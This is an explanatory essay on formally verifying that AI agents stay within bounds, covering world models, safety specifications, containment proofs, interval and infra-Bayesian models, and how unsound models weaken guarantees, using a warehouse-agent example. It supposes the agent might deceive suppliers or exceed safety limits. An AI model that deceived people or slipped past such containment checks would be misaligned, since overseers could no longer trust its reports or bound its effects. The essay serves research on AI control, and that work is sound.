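# Whether the world can be formalised enough to verify that an AI agent stays within bounds

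## What it means to verify that an AI agent stays within bounds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every case, not only in the cases someone tested. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it, with enormous effort, to a few pieces of critical software such as the operating-system kernel seL4. Since about 2022, a group of researchers has proposed extending it to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions with little human supervision. Under their proposal, a powerful agent would act only after a machine had checked a proof that its actions stay within limits people had written down. Whether this can work depends largely on how well people can formally describe the part of the world the agent acts on.

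### A proof about a small program

Suppose a robot's motor takes a speed in centimetres per second, and this function stands between the motor and whatever chooses the speed:

```
def limit(request):
    if request > 100:
        return 100
    else:
        return request
```

The property to prove is that the function never returns a number above 100. A tester would try 40, 99 and 5,000 and find nothing wrong. A proof has two cases. If the request is above 100, the function returns 100. Otherwise, it returns the request, which is at most 100. These cases cover every integer, so the property holds for any request, whether a careful engineer, a neural network or a saboteur chose it.

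Even this proof depends on a description of something outside it. Ordinary computer arithmetic on fractions includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every ordering comparison with that value comes out false, so the function passes it unchanged to the motor. The proof is correct for integers and doesn't cover this case. It also covers only the number sent to the motor, not the robot's actual speed. If someone has fitted larger wheels than the motor's settings assume, a command of 100 may produce 120 centimetres per second.

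Longer programs need proofs too long for anyone to check by hand. In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer writes the property next to the code and a tool tries to prove it. Some tools also produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program can check step by step. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a proof checker of about 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation. The idea appeals to people worried about powerful AI because an AI that nobody trusts can search for the proof, so long as people trust the checker.

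### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is the fullest statement of the proposal. The "guaranteed safe" system it describes has three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the agent's actions change the part of the world that matters. Formally, it is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the agent will observe. It returns a set because some events have no single defensible probability, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. For example, a model might allow any probability between zero and five percent that a pallet is not where the records place it. In machine learning, the same term often means a predictor that an agent has learned from data, and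 *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that can also be formally analysed. The proofs discussed here need an explicit model that people can read and audit.

The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which states or effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt, to each pair of a world model and a policy. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen and done so far. Specifications are hard to write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation of plain-language requirements into formal ones usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof built on the translation can give false assurance.

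The *verifier* is an algorithm that takes a policy and a world model and computes, or at least bounds, that number. The strongest verifiers produce a proof certificate. Weaker ones produce an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that improves with more computing time.

Every result of this kind has the same form: *in model M, policy π satisfies specification φ*. Logicians write it

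$$M, \pi \models \varphi$$

and the probabilistic version reads: under every distribution that M allows, π satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − δ. When φ sets limits on the agent's effects, the result is a containment guarantee.

### The missing premise

None of the three symbols in the formula stands for the real world. M is a text that somebody wrote. The verifier takes only M and π as inputs, so its answer does not depend on what happens in the real warehouse. To conclude that the real warehouse stays within φ, one needs the further premise that M allows everything that can happen there under π. (A model with that property is a sound over-approximation.) No theorem prover can supply this premise, because it concerns real forklifts and people. Dalrymple and colleagues include it in their definition, which requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification.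 The people who build the model must meet this requirement, and the verifier does not check that they have.

They also calculate how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then a policy proven safe over n steps satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that takes one step a minute takes 480 steps in an eight-hour shift. An error rate of one in a thousand leaves a guarantee of only 62 percent for the shift, and a guarantee of 99.9 percent needs an error rate of about one in 480,000. The calculation is pessimistic, since most modelling errors cause no harm, but it needs a value for ε that the proof cannot provide.

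The worry predates the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe, partly because such a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this well for physics. Current theories are extremely accurate within known domains, such as the mechanics of a forklift, and a specification can require the system to stay inside those domains.

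Their broader answer is that every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least lets others dispute them. That seems right, and it is an advantage over a safety claim that rests on testing alone, but being explicit does not make any particular M true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the model behind a proof has to cover everything that could follow from the policy and people have to be able to audit it, whereas a planner needs to predict well only along the course it intends to take, and its knowledge may be in a form nobody can read.

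### An agent that runs a warehouse

An AI agent that runs a warehouse might steer the robots, write to suppliers and buy stock. Its owner might set three bounds: no robot may come within one metre of a person, the agent may not deceive suppliers, and no purchase may move a market price by more than 1%. What would M have to contain for us to verify each bound?

For the one-metre bound, M must include the positions of robots and people, each robot's reaction time and braking power, and a maximum walking speed for people. M can allow for every path a person could take up to that speed, so it does not need to predict where anyone will go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour that nobody can predict. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per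 second. The robot covers 1.4 metres before it stops and the person covers 1.9, so the robot must react when they are still 4.3 metres apart to keep one metre between them. If a wet floor halves the braking, the distance becomes 6.9 metres. The proof uses only school arithmetic, but its figures are claims about the particular floor, brakes and people involved.

The exercise also exposes a fault in the bound. If M lets people walk where they like, no policy satisfies the bound as written, because a person can walk up to a robot that has already stopped. The owner must either fence people off or change the bound so that it only forbids robots to *move* within a metre of anyone. Writing the bound formally helps the owner find this out before the robots arrive.

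Verifying that an agent does not deceive requires a different sort of model. Suppose the agent writes to a supplier, "We have another offer at 40 euros a unit." That sentence is easy to check against a database of offers. But an agent deceives someone, roughly, when it causes them to believe something it takes to be false, so M would have to contain what the message means to the supplier, what the supplier believed before and after reading it, and what the agent itself took to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a specification about what an AI "believes" requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from it, which is difficult for an opaque system. The owner could restrict the agent to fixed templates whose blanks are filled from company records, and then prove that every blank matches the records. This would be useful, but it would not rule out deception, because a supplier can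 draw a false conclusion from true sentences.

The price bound depends on a comparison with something nobody observes, although it looks like the most mathematical of the three. The effect of a purchase is the difference between the price after it and the price there would have been without it. M therefore has to include the other buyers and sellers and their reactions to the order. The crudest such model makes the price rise by a fixed amount λ for each unit bought. With a price of 50 euros and λ at a tenth of a cent, an order of 500 units moves the price by 50 cents, exactly 1%, so the verifier only has to prove that no order exceeds 500 units. If trading is thin one week and λ is four times as large, the same order moves the price by 4% and breaks the bound, yet the certificate is still valid as a proof about M. The bound's wording also allows ten purchases in a row that each move the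 price by 0.9%.

### Leaving the neural network closed

None of this requires understanding the AI's internals. A separate field tries to verify neural networks themselves, and a typical result is that no sufficiently small change to an image alters the label a network gives it. An owner who fully understood the warehouse agent's network could use that knowledge to predict the agent's next order, but not the order's effect on the price. Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, and safety mostly concerns outcomes.

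They also consider extracting a readable policy from the network and proving properties of that policy instead. They suspect that the world model will often be simpler than the policy, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Chess is a favourable example, though, because people invented its rules.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how much can be verified about an agent without network access. It treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action from a fixed menu, and proves in Dafny that the software layer between the AI and the rest of the computer enforces its rules whichever action the AI chooses. The test case was PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. The proven rules were that the agent reads files only inside an assigned folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps.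 Because the proof does not rely on the AI behaving well, a more capable AI does not weaken it, provided that every effect the agent can have passes through that layer.

For the warehouse, this technique could prove that no order exceeds 500 units. It could not turn that cap into a 1% bound on price, because doing so requires λ. Moon and Varshney also place deception outside their scope. Even within the computer, they list three sources of failure: the proof fails, some real effect bypasses the modelled interface, or the formal policy does not capture what people wanted. Dafny detects only the first. The third occurred in their own experiments, when an AI-written specification left a field empty, so the rule about that field held trivially. The specification still passed all three of their quality checks.

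### From the Open Agency Architecture to guaranteed safe AI

The idea of verifying an agent against a model of the whole relevant world goes back to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft that David Dalrymple posted as "davidad" in December 2022. It proposed separating three jobs that a single neural network would otherwise do together: learning a model of the world, planning against it, and acting in real time. AI services would help write an enormous formal model for humans to review, and a checker would prove bounds on a policy before anyone deployed it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explained the plan in plainer terms in April 2023, and Dalrymple proofread their account.

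Tegmark and Omohundro followed in September 2023 with a bolder version. They wanted powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof of its own compliance, and they expected such code to replace neural networks in deployed systems. They assert in their introduction that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They are more cautious in their closing list of open problems, which includes bounding the errors in formal approximations of physical systems and building a framework for "provably compliant governance". The social part of the claim was therefore still a research goal. The 2024 paper with Skalse then brought the various proposals under one definition. Dalrymple took his own version into a British government research programme, set out in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024).

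Dalrymple's draft was candid about what had to be true for the plan to work, and its hypotheses help to place the question of formalising the world:

- *Scientific sufficiency*: it is feasible to build a world model that captures the critical dynamics accurately enough, and that humans understand as well as they understand existing science. In Kolly and Segerie's gloss, good behaviour in the model would then ensure good behaviour in reality.
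- *Deontic sufficiency*: some set of human-readable features exists such that keeping them within limits makes existential safety very likely. Kolly and Segerie pass on his analogy that one can protect a listener's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music.
- *Model-checking feasibility*: an algorithm can establish reliable bounds on how a trained policy behaves in that model, with AI used to speed up the checking but unable to affect its correctness.

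(A further thesis holds that training can make agents finish and stop within a time limit.)

Whether the world can be formalised well enough is a question of scientific sufficiency. Deontic sufficiency also matters when a bound uses a concept, such as deception, that somebody must first express in the vocabulary of the model, M. Model-checking feasibility concerns computation, and even if it is fully granted, M is no closer to being true.

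Opinions on scientific sufficiency differed from the start. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expected the modelling effort to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They put completeness first among the difficulties, and found it unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include. In his later post *a list of core ai safety problems*, Dalrymple accepts that nobody will have enough information about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence causes a catastrophe, and aims instead for guaranteed bounds on the probability of catastrophe.

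He also expected that if any of the hypotheses failed, the failure would be discovered before deployment, so the attempt would flop without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible for model-checking feasibility, since the checker would keep running without producing a certificate. It is much less clear for scientific sufficiency. Leaving the wet floor out of the model makes the proof easier, because there is one fewer way for the robot to come too close. The draft includes AI services that generate scenarios which the model allows and humans find surprising, but these would help only if somebody looking at the scenarios noticed that the floor is always dry.

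## How a proof about a model can hold for the world

Leaving the wet floor out of a model is dangerous because the model then rules out something that can happen. Allowing things that never happen doesn't invalidate a safety proof. Suppose the model lets the floor be wet on any day, but the real floor is always dry. A proof that covers wet and dry days still covers every real day, and the only effect is that the robots brake earlier than they need to.

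To put this generally, call one complete course of events a behaviour: where the robots went, what the suppliers replied, what the agent bought. Let R be the set of behaviours that can really occur under the agent's policy, B(M) the set that the world model M allows, and Φ the set that satisfies the specification. The verifier proves that B(M) lies inside Φ. If R also lies inside B(M), then

$$R \subseteq B(M) \subseteq \Phi$$

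and no real behaviour can violate the specification. Probabilities work the same way: if the true distribution over behaviours is among those M allows, the proven limit δ on the chance of a violation holds in the world too.

The argument works only for claims that something never or rarely happens. Suppose someone proves that the agent *can* clear Friday's orders by finding a behaviour in M in which it does. That behaviour may be one of the surplus ones that never occur in the world. A model built for safety proofs can therefore be poor for planning, and an agent may need a second, more precise model to plan with.

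### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can list every behaviour of a warehouse, so a modeller has to establish soundness one step at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction by comparing two routes from the same real state. In the first, the world takes a step and the modeller then describes the result in the model's terms. In the second, the modeller describes the starting state and the model then takes the step. The abstraction is sound if the model's result always allows for the real one. If this holds for every step, it holds for runs of any length, because each step begins where the last one ended.

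For example, a model might divide an aisle into squares one metre long and record only which square a robot is in. The real robot moves half a metre per step. One step takes it from 3.2 metres to 3.7, still in square 3, but the next takes it to 4.2, in square 4. The model has the same description for both starting points, so it must allow both outcomes. After ten steps the robot has moved five metres, while the model allows it to be anywhere from square 3 to square 13. The model is sound, but nobody can use it to prove that the robot has left its starting square.

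### Vague and sound, precise and unsound

In logic, a system is sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A world model M is sound if R lies inside B(M). It would be complete if it allowed nothing beyond R, so that every true claim about what cannot happen followed from M.

In 2025 Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 framework, illustrated the difference with a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees and leaves its exact value open. Suppose this is the temperature of the room where the robots charge, which really peaks at 38 degrees. The model is vague but sound, because the true peak is within its bound. A second model gives a precise peak of 31.4 degrees, which is wrong, so that model is unsound. If the safety limit is 60 degrees, the vague model is enough to prove that the room stays within it. If the limit is 45, the vague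 model is not enough, although the room does stay below 45. If the limit is 35, the second model yields a proof that the room stays within it, which is false. An incomplete model thus makes the verifier reject some safe plans, while an unsound one can make it approve unsafe plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the model is the most cautious and the specification has to hold in all possible worlds. The cap of 500 units per order can hold at level 5 because it concerns only what the agent sends, but a 1% bound on price can't, since in some possible world a single order doubles the price. A bound on outcomes needs a model that excludes some possible worlds, and somebody has to justify excluding them. At level 4 the justification is a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, and at level 3 it is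 an audit by human experts.

### Sets of outcomes and intervals of probability

The simplest way to allow for uncertainty in a model is nondeterminism. The model lists several possible next states or patterns of behaviour without giving their probabilities. For instance, a supplier may accept an order, refuse it or never answer. The verifier must check the specification for every possibility listed. But such a model also allows every supplier to refuse every order for ever, so nobody can use it to prove that the shelves will seldom be empty.

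An ordinary Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and an exact probability for each next state after each action. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) replaces each exact probability with a lower and an upper bound, and treats the result as the set of all exact processes that fit those bounds. The paper uses these intervals to express uncertainty about a probability, or to cover variation among detailed states that the modeller has lumped together, such as different positions inside one grid square. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents these models as an efficiently solvable special case of a wider class with imprecise parameters.

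*IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which describes a software package for such models, sets out the definitions. For each state s and action a, the feasible set contains every distribution that respects the bounds:

$$\Gamma_{s,a} = \Big\{\, p : \underline{P}(s,a,s') \le p(s') \le \overline{P}(s,a,s') \text{ for all } s', \ \textstyle\sum_{s'} p(s') = 1 \Big\}$$

An adversary is a function that assigns one feasible distribution to each situation. Once the policy and the adversary are fixed, the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain, in which the probability of a violation has a single value. The guarantee is the largest such probability over all adversaries.

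One can compute it backwards from the end. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of leaving the bounds within k steps, starting from state s. It equals 1 if s is already out of bounds, and V_0 is 0 everywhere else. For every state still within bounds,

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{p \,\in\, \Gamma_{s,\pi(s)}} \ \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_k(s')$$

To design a policy instead of checking one, put a minimum over actions in front of the maximum.

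The maximum is easy to compute. The calculation starts by giving every next state its lower-bound probability. It then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the next most dangerous, and so on until none remains. For example, a robot nearing a junction might pass freely with probability 0.90 to 0.99, have to wait with probability 0.01 to 0.08, and come too close to a person with probability 0 to 0.03. Suppose the risk from then on is 0 after passing, 0.1 after waiting and 1 after coming too close. The lower bounds add up to 0.91, which leaves 0.09 to distribute. Coming too close gets 0.03 of it and waiting gets the other 0.06, so the worst-case risk is 0.03 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.1, or 3.7%. The most favourable distribution gives a risk of 0.1%.

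*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) repeats this ordering trick at each round and proves that the results converge to lower and upper bounds on each state's optimal value over the whole family of processes. Researchers are still improving the method. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) first fixes the values of states where success or failure is certain, then starts every other state with a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1 and updates both.

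The recursion adds pessimism by letting the adversary choose afresh at every state and step, even when the real unknown is one fixed quantity, such as the floor's grip. The model therefore allows floors whose grip changes at the worst moments. The bound stays sound, but it is looser than it needs to be.

### When nobody can supply a probability

Intervals limit each probability separately, and some knowledge has a different form. A manager might know only that late deliveries are at least twice as likely as lost ones. A credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions, can express this. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) The cautious value of a reward f is its lowest expected value over the set:

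$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}[f] = \inf_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[f]$$

For a risk, one takes the highest expected value instead.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Option one pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, option two with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round, even in a hostile way, so an agent can't learn anything about the next round from past ones. An agent that goes by the worst case always takes option two, which guarantees 0.4 on average. It does so even if option one has paid better for a long time, because whoever sets the probabilities could be baiting it. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, a single probability distribution over the possible environments. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge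 that a uniform prior would also lead to option two.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) presents infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on this kind of caution, as an answer to misspecified priors. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true environment, or something very close to it, is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is a small part of the world cannot hold a complete description of it, so this assumption is implausible outside toy problems. In the infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can be a set of environments, and the set only has to contain the true one. Sound over-approximation in verification relaxes the requirement in the same way.

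Updating such a set is the difficult part. Ordinary conditioning discards everything that could have happened and did not. If an agent judges plans by the worst member of a set, discarding those branches can change which member is worst, and the agent may then drop a plan that it had good reason to adopt. The theory therefore represents each possibility as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution over histories, λ is a weight, and b is a constant that stores the value of the branches an observation has ruled out. The pair values a reward f at

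$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

and the agent takes the lowest value over all its pairs. With only one pair, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* extends the idea to Markov decision processes by attaching a credal set to every transition. A modeller can then merge detailed states, leave their dynamics unspecified, and keep a performance guarantee for the full process. Givan and colleagues similarly use intervals, a simpler kind of set, for lumped states. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* connects these processes to stochastic games, in which a second player's moves affect what happens next.

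Working systems are still tiny. Aryal and colleagues present their system as the first proof of concept, and it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In their main test one of two options pays better, but in "risky" worlds that option sometimes loses 1,000. They made 99% of worlds risky and gave a Bayesian agent a prior of 1% that its world was risky. Its catastrophe rate was 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Its median regret, the reward lost compared with the best fully informed policy, was 610 against 10. A Bayesian agent that had the correct prior and chose in the same way as the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well. When 99% of worlds were safe, caution raised the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret to 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

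The infra-Bayesian agent didn't need a probability for the trap, but taking the worst case over its list of possibilities helped only because its designers had put the trap on the list. So the theory removes the need for a single probability but still depends on the premise that R lies inside B(M). Much of the learning theory is also unfinished. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves bounds on regret for repeated choices under credal sets, but leaves open when an agent can compute such choices efficiently and how to extend the results to full reinforcement learning.

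### How a true bound becomes vacuous

A small uncertainty about the risk at each step can become a large one over many steps. Suppose that the warehouse, while within its bounds, has between a 1 in 1,000,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving them at the next step. With a constant chance p per step, the recursion becomes V_{k+1} = p + (1 − p)V_k. The risk over n steps is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which compounds as in the earlier calculation for modelling errors. Over 10,000 steps, or about 21 shifts, the risk is about 1% at the lower end of the interval and about 63% at the upper end. The verifier can certify only that the risk is at most about 63%, even if the true risk is close to 1%.

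| Number of steps | Chance per step 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

These figures are exact for independent steps. They are also valid bounds for dependent steps, provided the interval holds regardless of what happened in earlier steps. If the interval describes only each step's overall chance, one can only add up the chances, and 10,000 × 1/10,000 gives a risk of "at most 100%". That bound is vacuous, and a bound of 63% is hardly more useful to an owner deciding whether to switch the agent on.

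One remedy is a shorter horizon, since the same interval gives a bound of 1% over 100 steps. Ammann points out that an operator can verify the agent for a short period, then verify it again or shut it down. Short periods help if something useful happens between them, such as an inspection that finds the worn brake. If the operator only reruns the same proof with the same interval, 100 periods at 1% each bring the bound on the total risk back to 63%.

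The other remedy is to narrow the interval, which takes evidence. If N independent steps under constant conditions produce no violation, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation per step is below roughly 3/N. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 steps without a violation, or about 63 shifts. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000,000 takes three million, or 17 years at one shift a day. Engineers can establish low failure rates sooner by reasoning about components. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, if two redundant components fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so two sensors that each miss a person once in 1,000 times both miss her once in a million. But independence is also a claim about the warehouse, and it may be false, since a cloud of dust could blind both sensors at once.

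Bounds without probabilities can become vacuous too. If a robot estimates its position from its wheels, and the possible error grows by one centimetre per step, then after 200 steps the model allows it to be anywhere across a four-metre aisle. A new position measurement shrinks the range of possible positions again. In chaotic systems, the error multiplies at each step instead of growing by a fixed amount, so the bound becomes vacuous much sooner.

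### How small errors in a model add up

Often the modeller has no interval, only a best estimate and some limit on how wrong it is. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, shows what such an estimate is worth. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, call one Markov decision process an α-approximation of another if no transition probability and no payoff differs by more than α. They proved that a policy's expected return over T steps then differs by at most ε between the two, provided that α is of the order of

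$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G}\right)^2$$

or smaller, where N is the number of states and G the largest return that T steps can bring. (For a safety bound, let the return be 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so that G is 1.)

The proof separates rare transitions from common ones. The chance that a run of T steps uses any transition with probability below some threshold β is at most βNT, so those runs contribute little. On all other runs, an error of α is at most a fraction α/β of the true probability, and over T steps these fractions compound to a factor of at most (1 + α/β)^T. Setting β to the square root of α keeps both contributions small, which is why the formula contains a square.

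Taken literally, the requirement cannot be met in practice. For 1,000 states, a shift of 480 steps and a tolerance of one percentage point, every probability would have to be right to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and this leaves out a constant that makes the requirement even stricter. Kearns and Singh only needed to show that the requirement grows polynomially, and later versions are far less demanding. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a version that measures error as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model's next-state distribution is never off by more than ε, then after H steps the predicted and real distributions over states differ by at most min{1, Hε}. With ε at 1 in 10,000, even this bound reaches its maximum of 1 after 10,000 steps.

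Lobel and Parr (2024) found in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the standard argument overcounts error. It adds more error at every step, even after the accumulated error exceeds the total probability of 1. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions and show that at least (1 − ε)^t of it remains after t steps. (They write ε/2 because their measure of error is twice as large.) In the example, at least 37% of the overlap remains after 10,000 steps, so the predicted risk could be wrong by as much as 63 percentage points.

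The correction matters most when errors are large. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the older bound grows with the square of the effective horizon in the version of the lemma where later rewards count for less. With an effective horizon of 100 steps and an error of 0.1 on Lobel and Parr's scale, the older bound permits an error of 495 in a quantity that cannot exceed 100. The new bound gives 83, which is possible but still too loose for most purposes. Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve on the new bound without knowing more about the errors. Their proof uses two very simple worlds. In one, a system stays in the good state forever, and in the other it slips into the bad state with probability ε at each step.

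### Measuring the error of a learned model

All these results take ε as given, and the worst-case versions need it to hold in every state and for every action, including actions the agent has never tried. The 2022 survey also gives a version that uses the average error on the collected data, plus a term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that gathered the data. An error rate measured while people ran the warehouse is therefore weak evidence of the model's error when an agent runs it differently.

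Recent work on learned models has the same problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* says that researchers can already learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, a limit on how far the compressed model departs from the environment it represents. But the paper calls current estimators conservative and often static, because they assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored everything. It gives the example of a delivery robot that was trained in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data included none of the forklifts that use it. The paper proposes re-estimating the error locally as the agent moves and marking such routes as uncertified. This is a research agenda, and the paper offers no error measurements from a working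 warehouse.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* avoids the compounding of errors by predicting how good each option will turn out, without simulating the steps in between. If that prediction is never off by more than ε, choosing the option with the best prediction loses at most 2ε, however long the horizon. This helps safety less than it seems, because the ε still has to hold for every option in every situation, and there is no longer a step-by-step model to audit.

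### Can a sound bound also be useful?

In her 2025 defence of guaranteed safe AI, Ammann agrees with critics that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that soundness is enough. Modellers can use probabilities where the science supports them and sets where it doesn't, and skip detail below the level that matters. She restricts the claim to domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics. She names electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates and leaves out chatbots. She expects AI tools to speed up the modelling and runtime monitors to detect departures from the model.

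In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why. Replying to Ammann, he dismissed as absurd the idea that anyone could feasibly build over-approximations that are both sound and non-vacuous. He likes runtime monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

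That last argument seems wrong. The guarantee depends on R lying inside B(M), and a monitor checks for evidence that it does not. His main objection is much harder to answer, because it is easy to make a model sound or useful but hard to make it both. Ammann cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat in simulation with three extra springs. The approximation was useful, since it was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody knows whether it is sound because, as Ammann says, it has no certified error bound.

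The two also disagree about DNA synthesis machines, which Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested should have to prove their products safe. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean predicting what a sequence does in the human body, and said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. (Omohundro answered that the machine would only have to check sequences against an approved list, so whoever approves the list would have to work out the biology.) Ammann thinks a cautious prediction is possible. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the pair could let the virus in. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which she is willing to accept.

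It is less clear whether the test is sound. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a test that checked only pairs of proteins could pass an influenza virus. Ammann wants to model a small patch of membrane around each pair, and that patch could include the sugars, but only if someone thought to add them.

A trial in a domain that Ammann considers suitable would tell us more than further argument. The modellers would have to publish M and all its intervals before the agent started. Observers could then count how often something happened that M had ruled out. They would also have to record the certified risk and how much work the agent did, because an M that allowed everything would never be contradicted, and a verifier could keep the risk low by keeping all the robots parked. If the certified risk over 10,000 steps were 1%, most orders still went out, and people paid to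 find forbidden transitions found none, Hatfield-Dodds would be wrong about that domain. He has said he would love to see a demonstration, even one that lost him his bet. If several competent teams tried and could only get useful bounds by making M unsound, Ammann's case would look weak even in that domain.

Success in such a trial would still be weaker evidence than failure. A single transition outside M would refute soundness, but if none occurred, the trial would only put an upper bound on their frequency under its conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and a warehouse agent would do so on a small scale whenever it rerouted the robots or changed suppliers.

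## Why omitted parts of the world weaken a containment guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that the warehouse agent has at most a one in a million chance of breaking a bound. The figure holds for the real warehouse only if the model includes everything that matters, and nobody can be certain that it does. That doubt limits how much safety the owner can claim. An agent that optimises can also make a harmless omission harmful, and people cannot list the omissions in advance.

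### How doubt about the model limits the claim

Let q be the chance that the model is unsound. Let r be the risk that the agent breaks the bound if the model is sound, and h the risk if it is not. Then

$$\text{total risk} = (1 - q)\,r + q\,h \;\le\; r + q$$

The proof limits the risk of harm only if the model of the world is sound. If it limits that risk to one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, the total risk is at most 1.0001%. Even if a better proof lowers the one in a million to one in a billion, the limit on the total is still about 1%. To claim a lower total, the owner has to gain confidence in the model or show that harm is unlikely even if the model is unsound.

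The real risk may be well below this limit. If an unsound model led to a violation only one time in a hundred, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundred times the proven figure.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this argument about scientific reports on catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They argue that allowing for such flaws tends to raise the estimate rather than lower it, because when the stated probability is already tiny, practically any other value is higher.

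*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case from physics, in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that confident in a chain of reasoning, so nearly all the remaining risk is that the reasoning is wrong.

### Where a figure like 1% could come from

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation, and the argument is sound only if all three are good enough. Machine-checked proofs nearly eliminate mistakes in the calculation. This matters because about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. The theory behind the one-metre bound is ordinary mechanics, which nobody doubts at warehouse speeds. Almost all the remaining doubt therefore concerns the model. A proof checker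 can miss even simple mistakes in the model, such as a braking figure given in feet instead of metres. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because imperial and metric units were mixed up.

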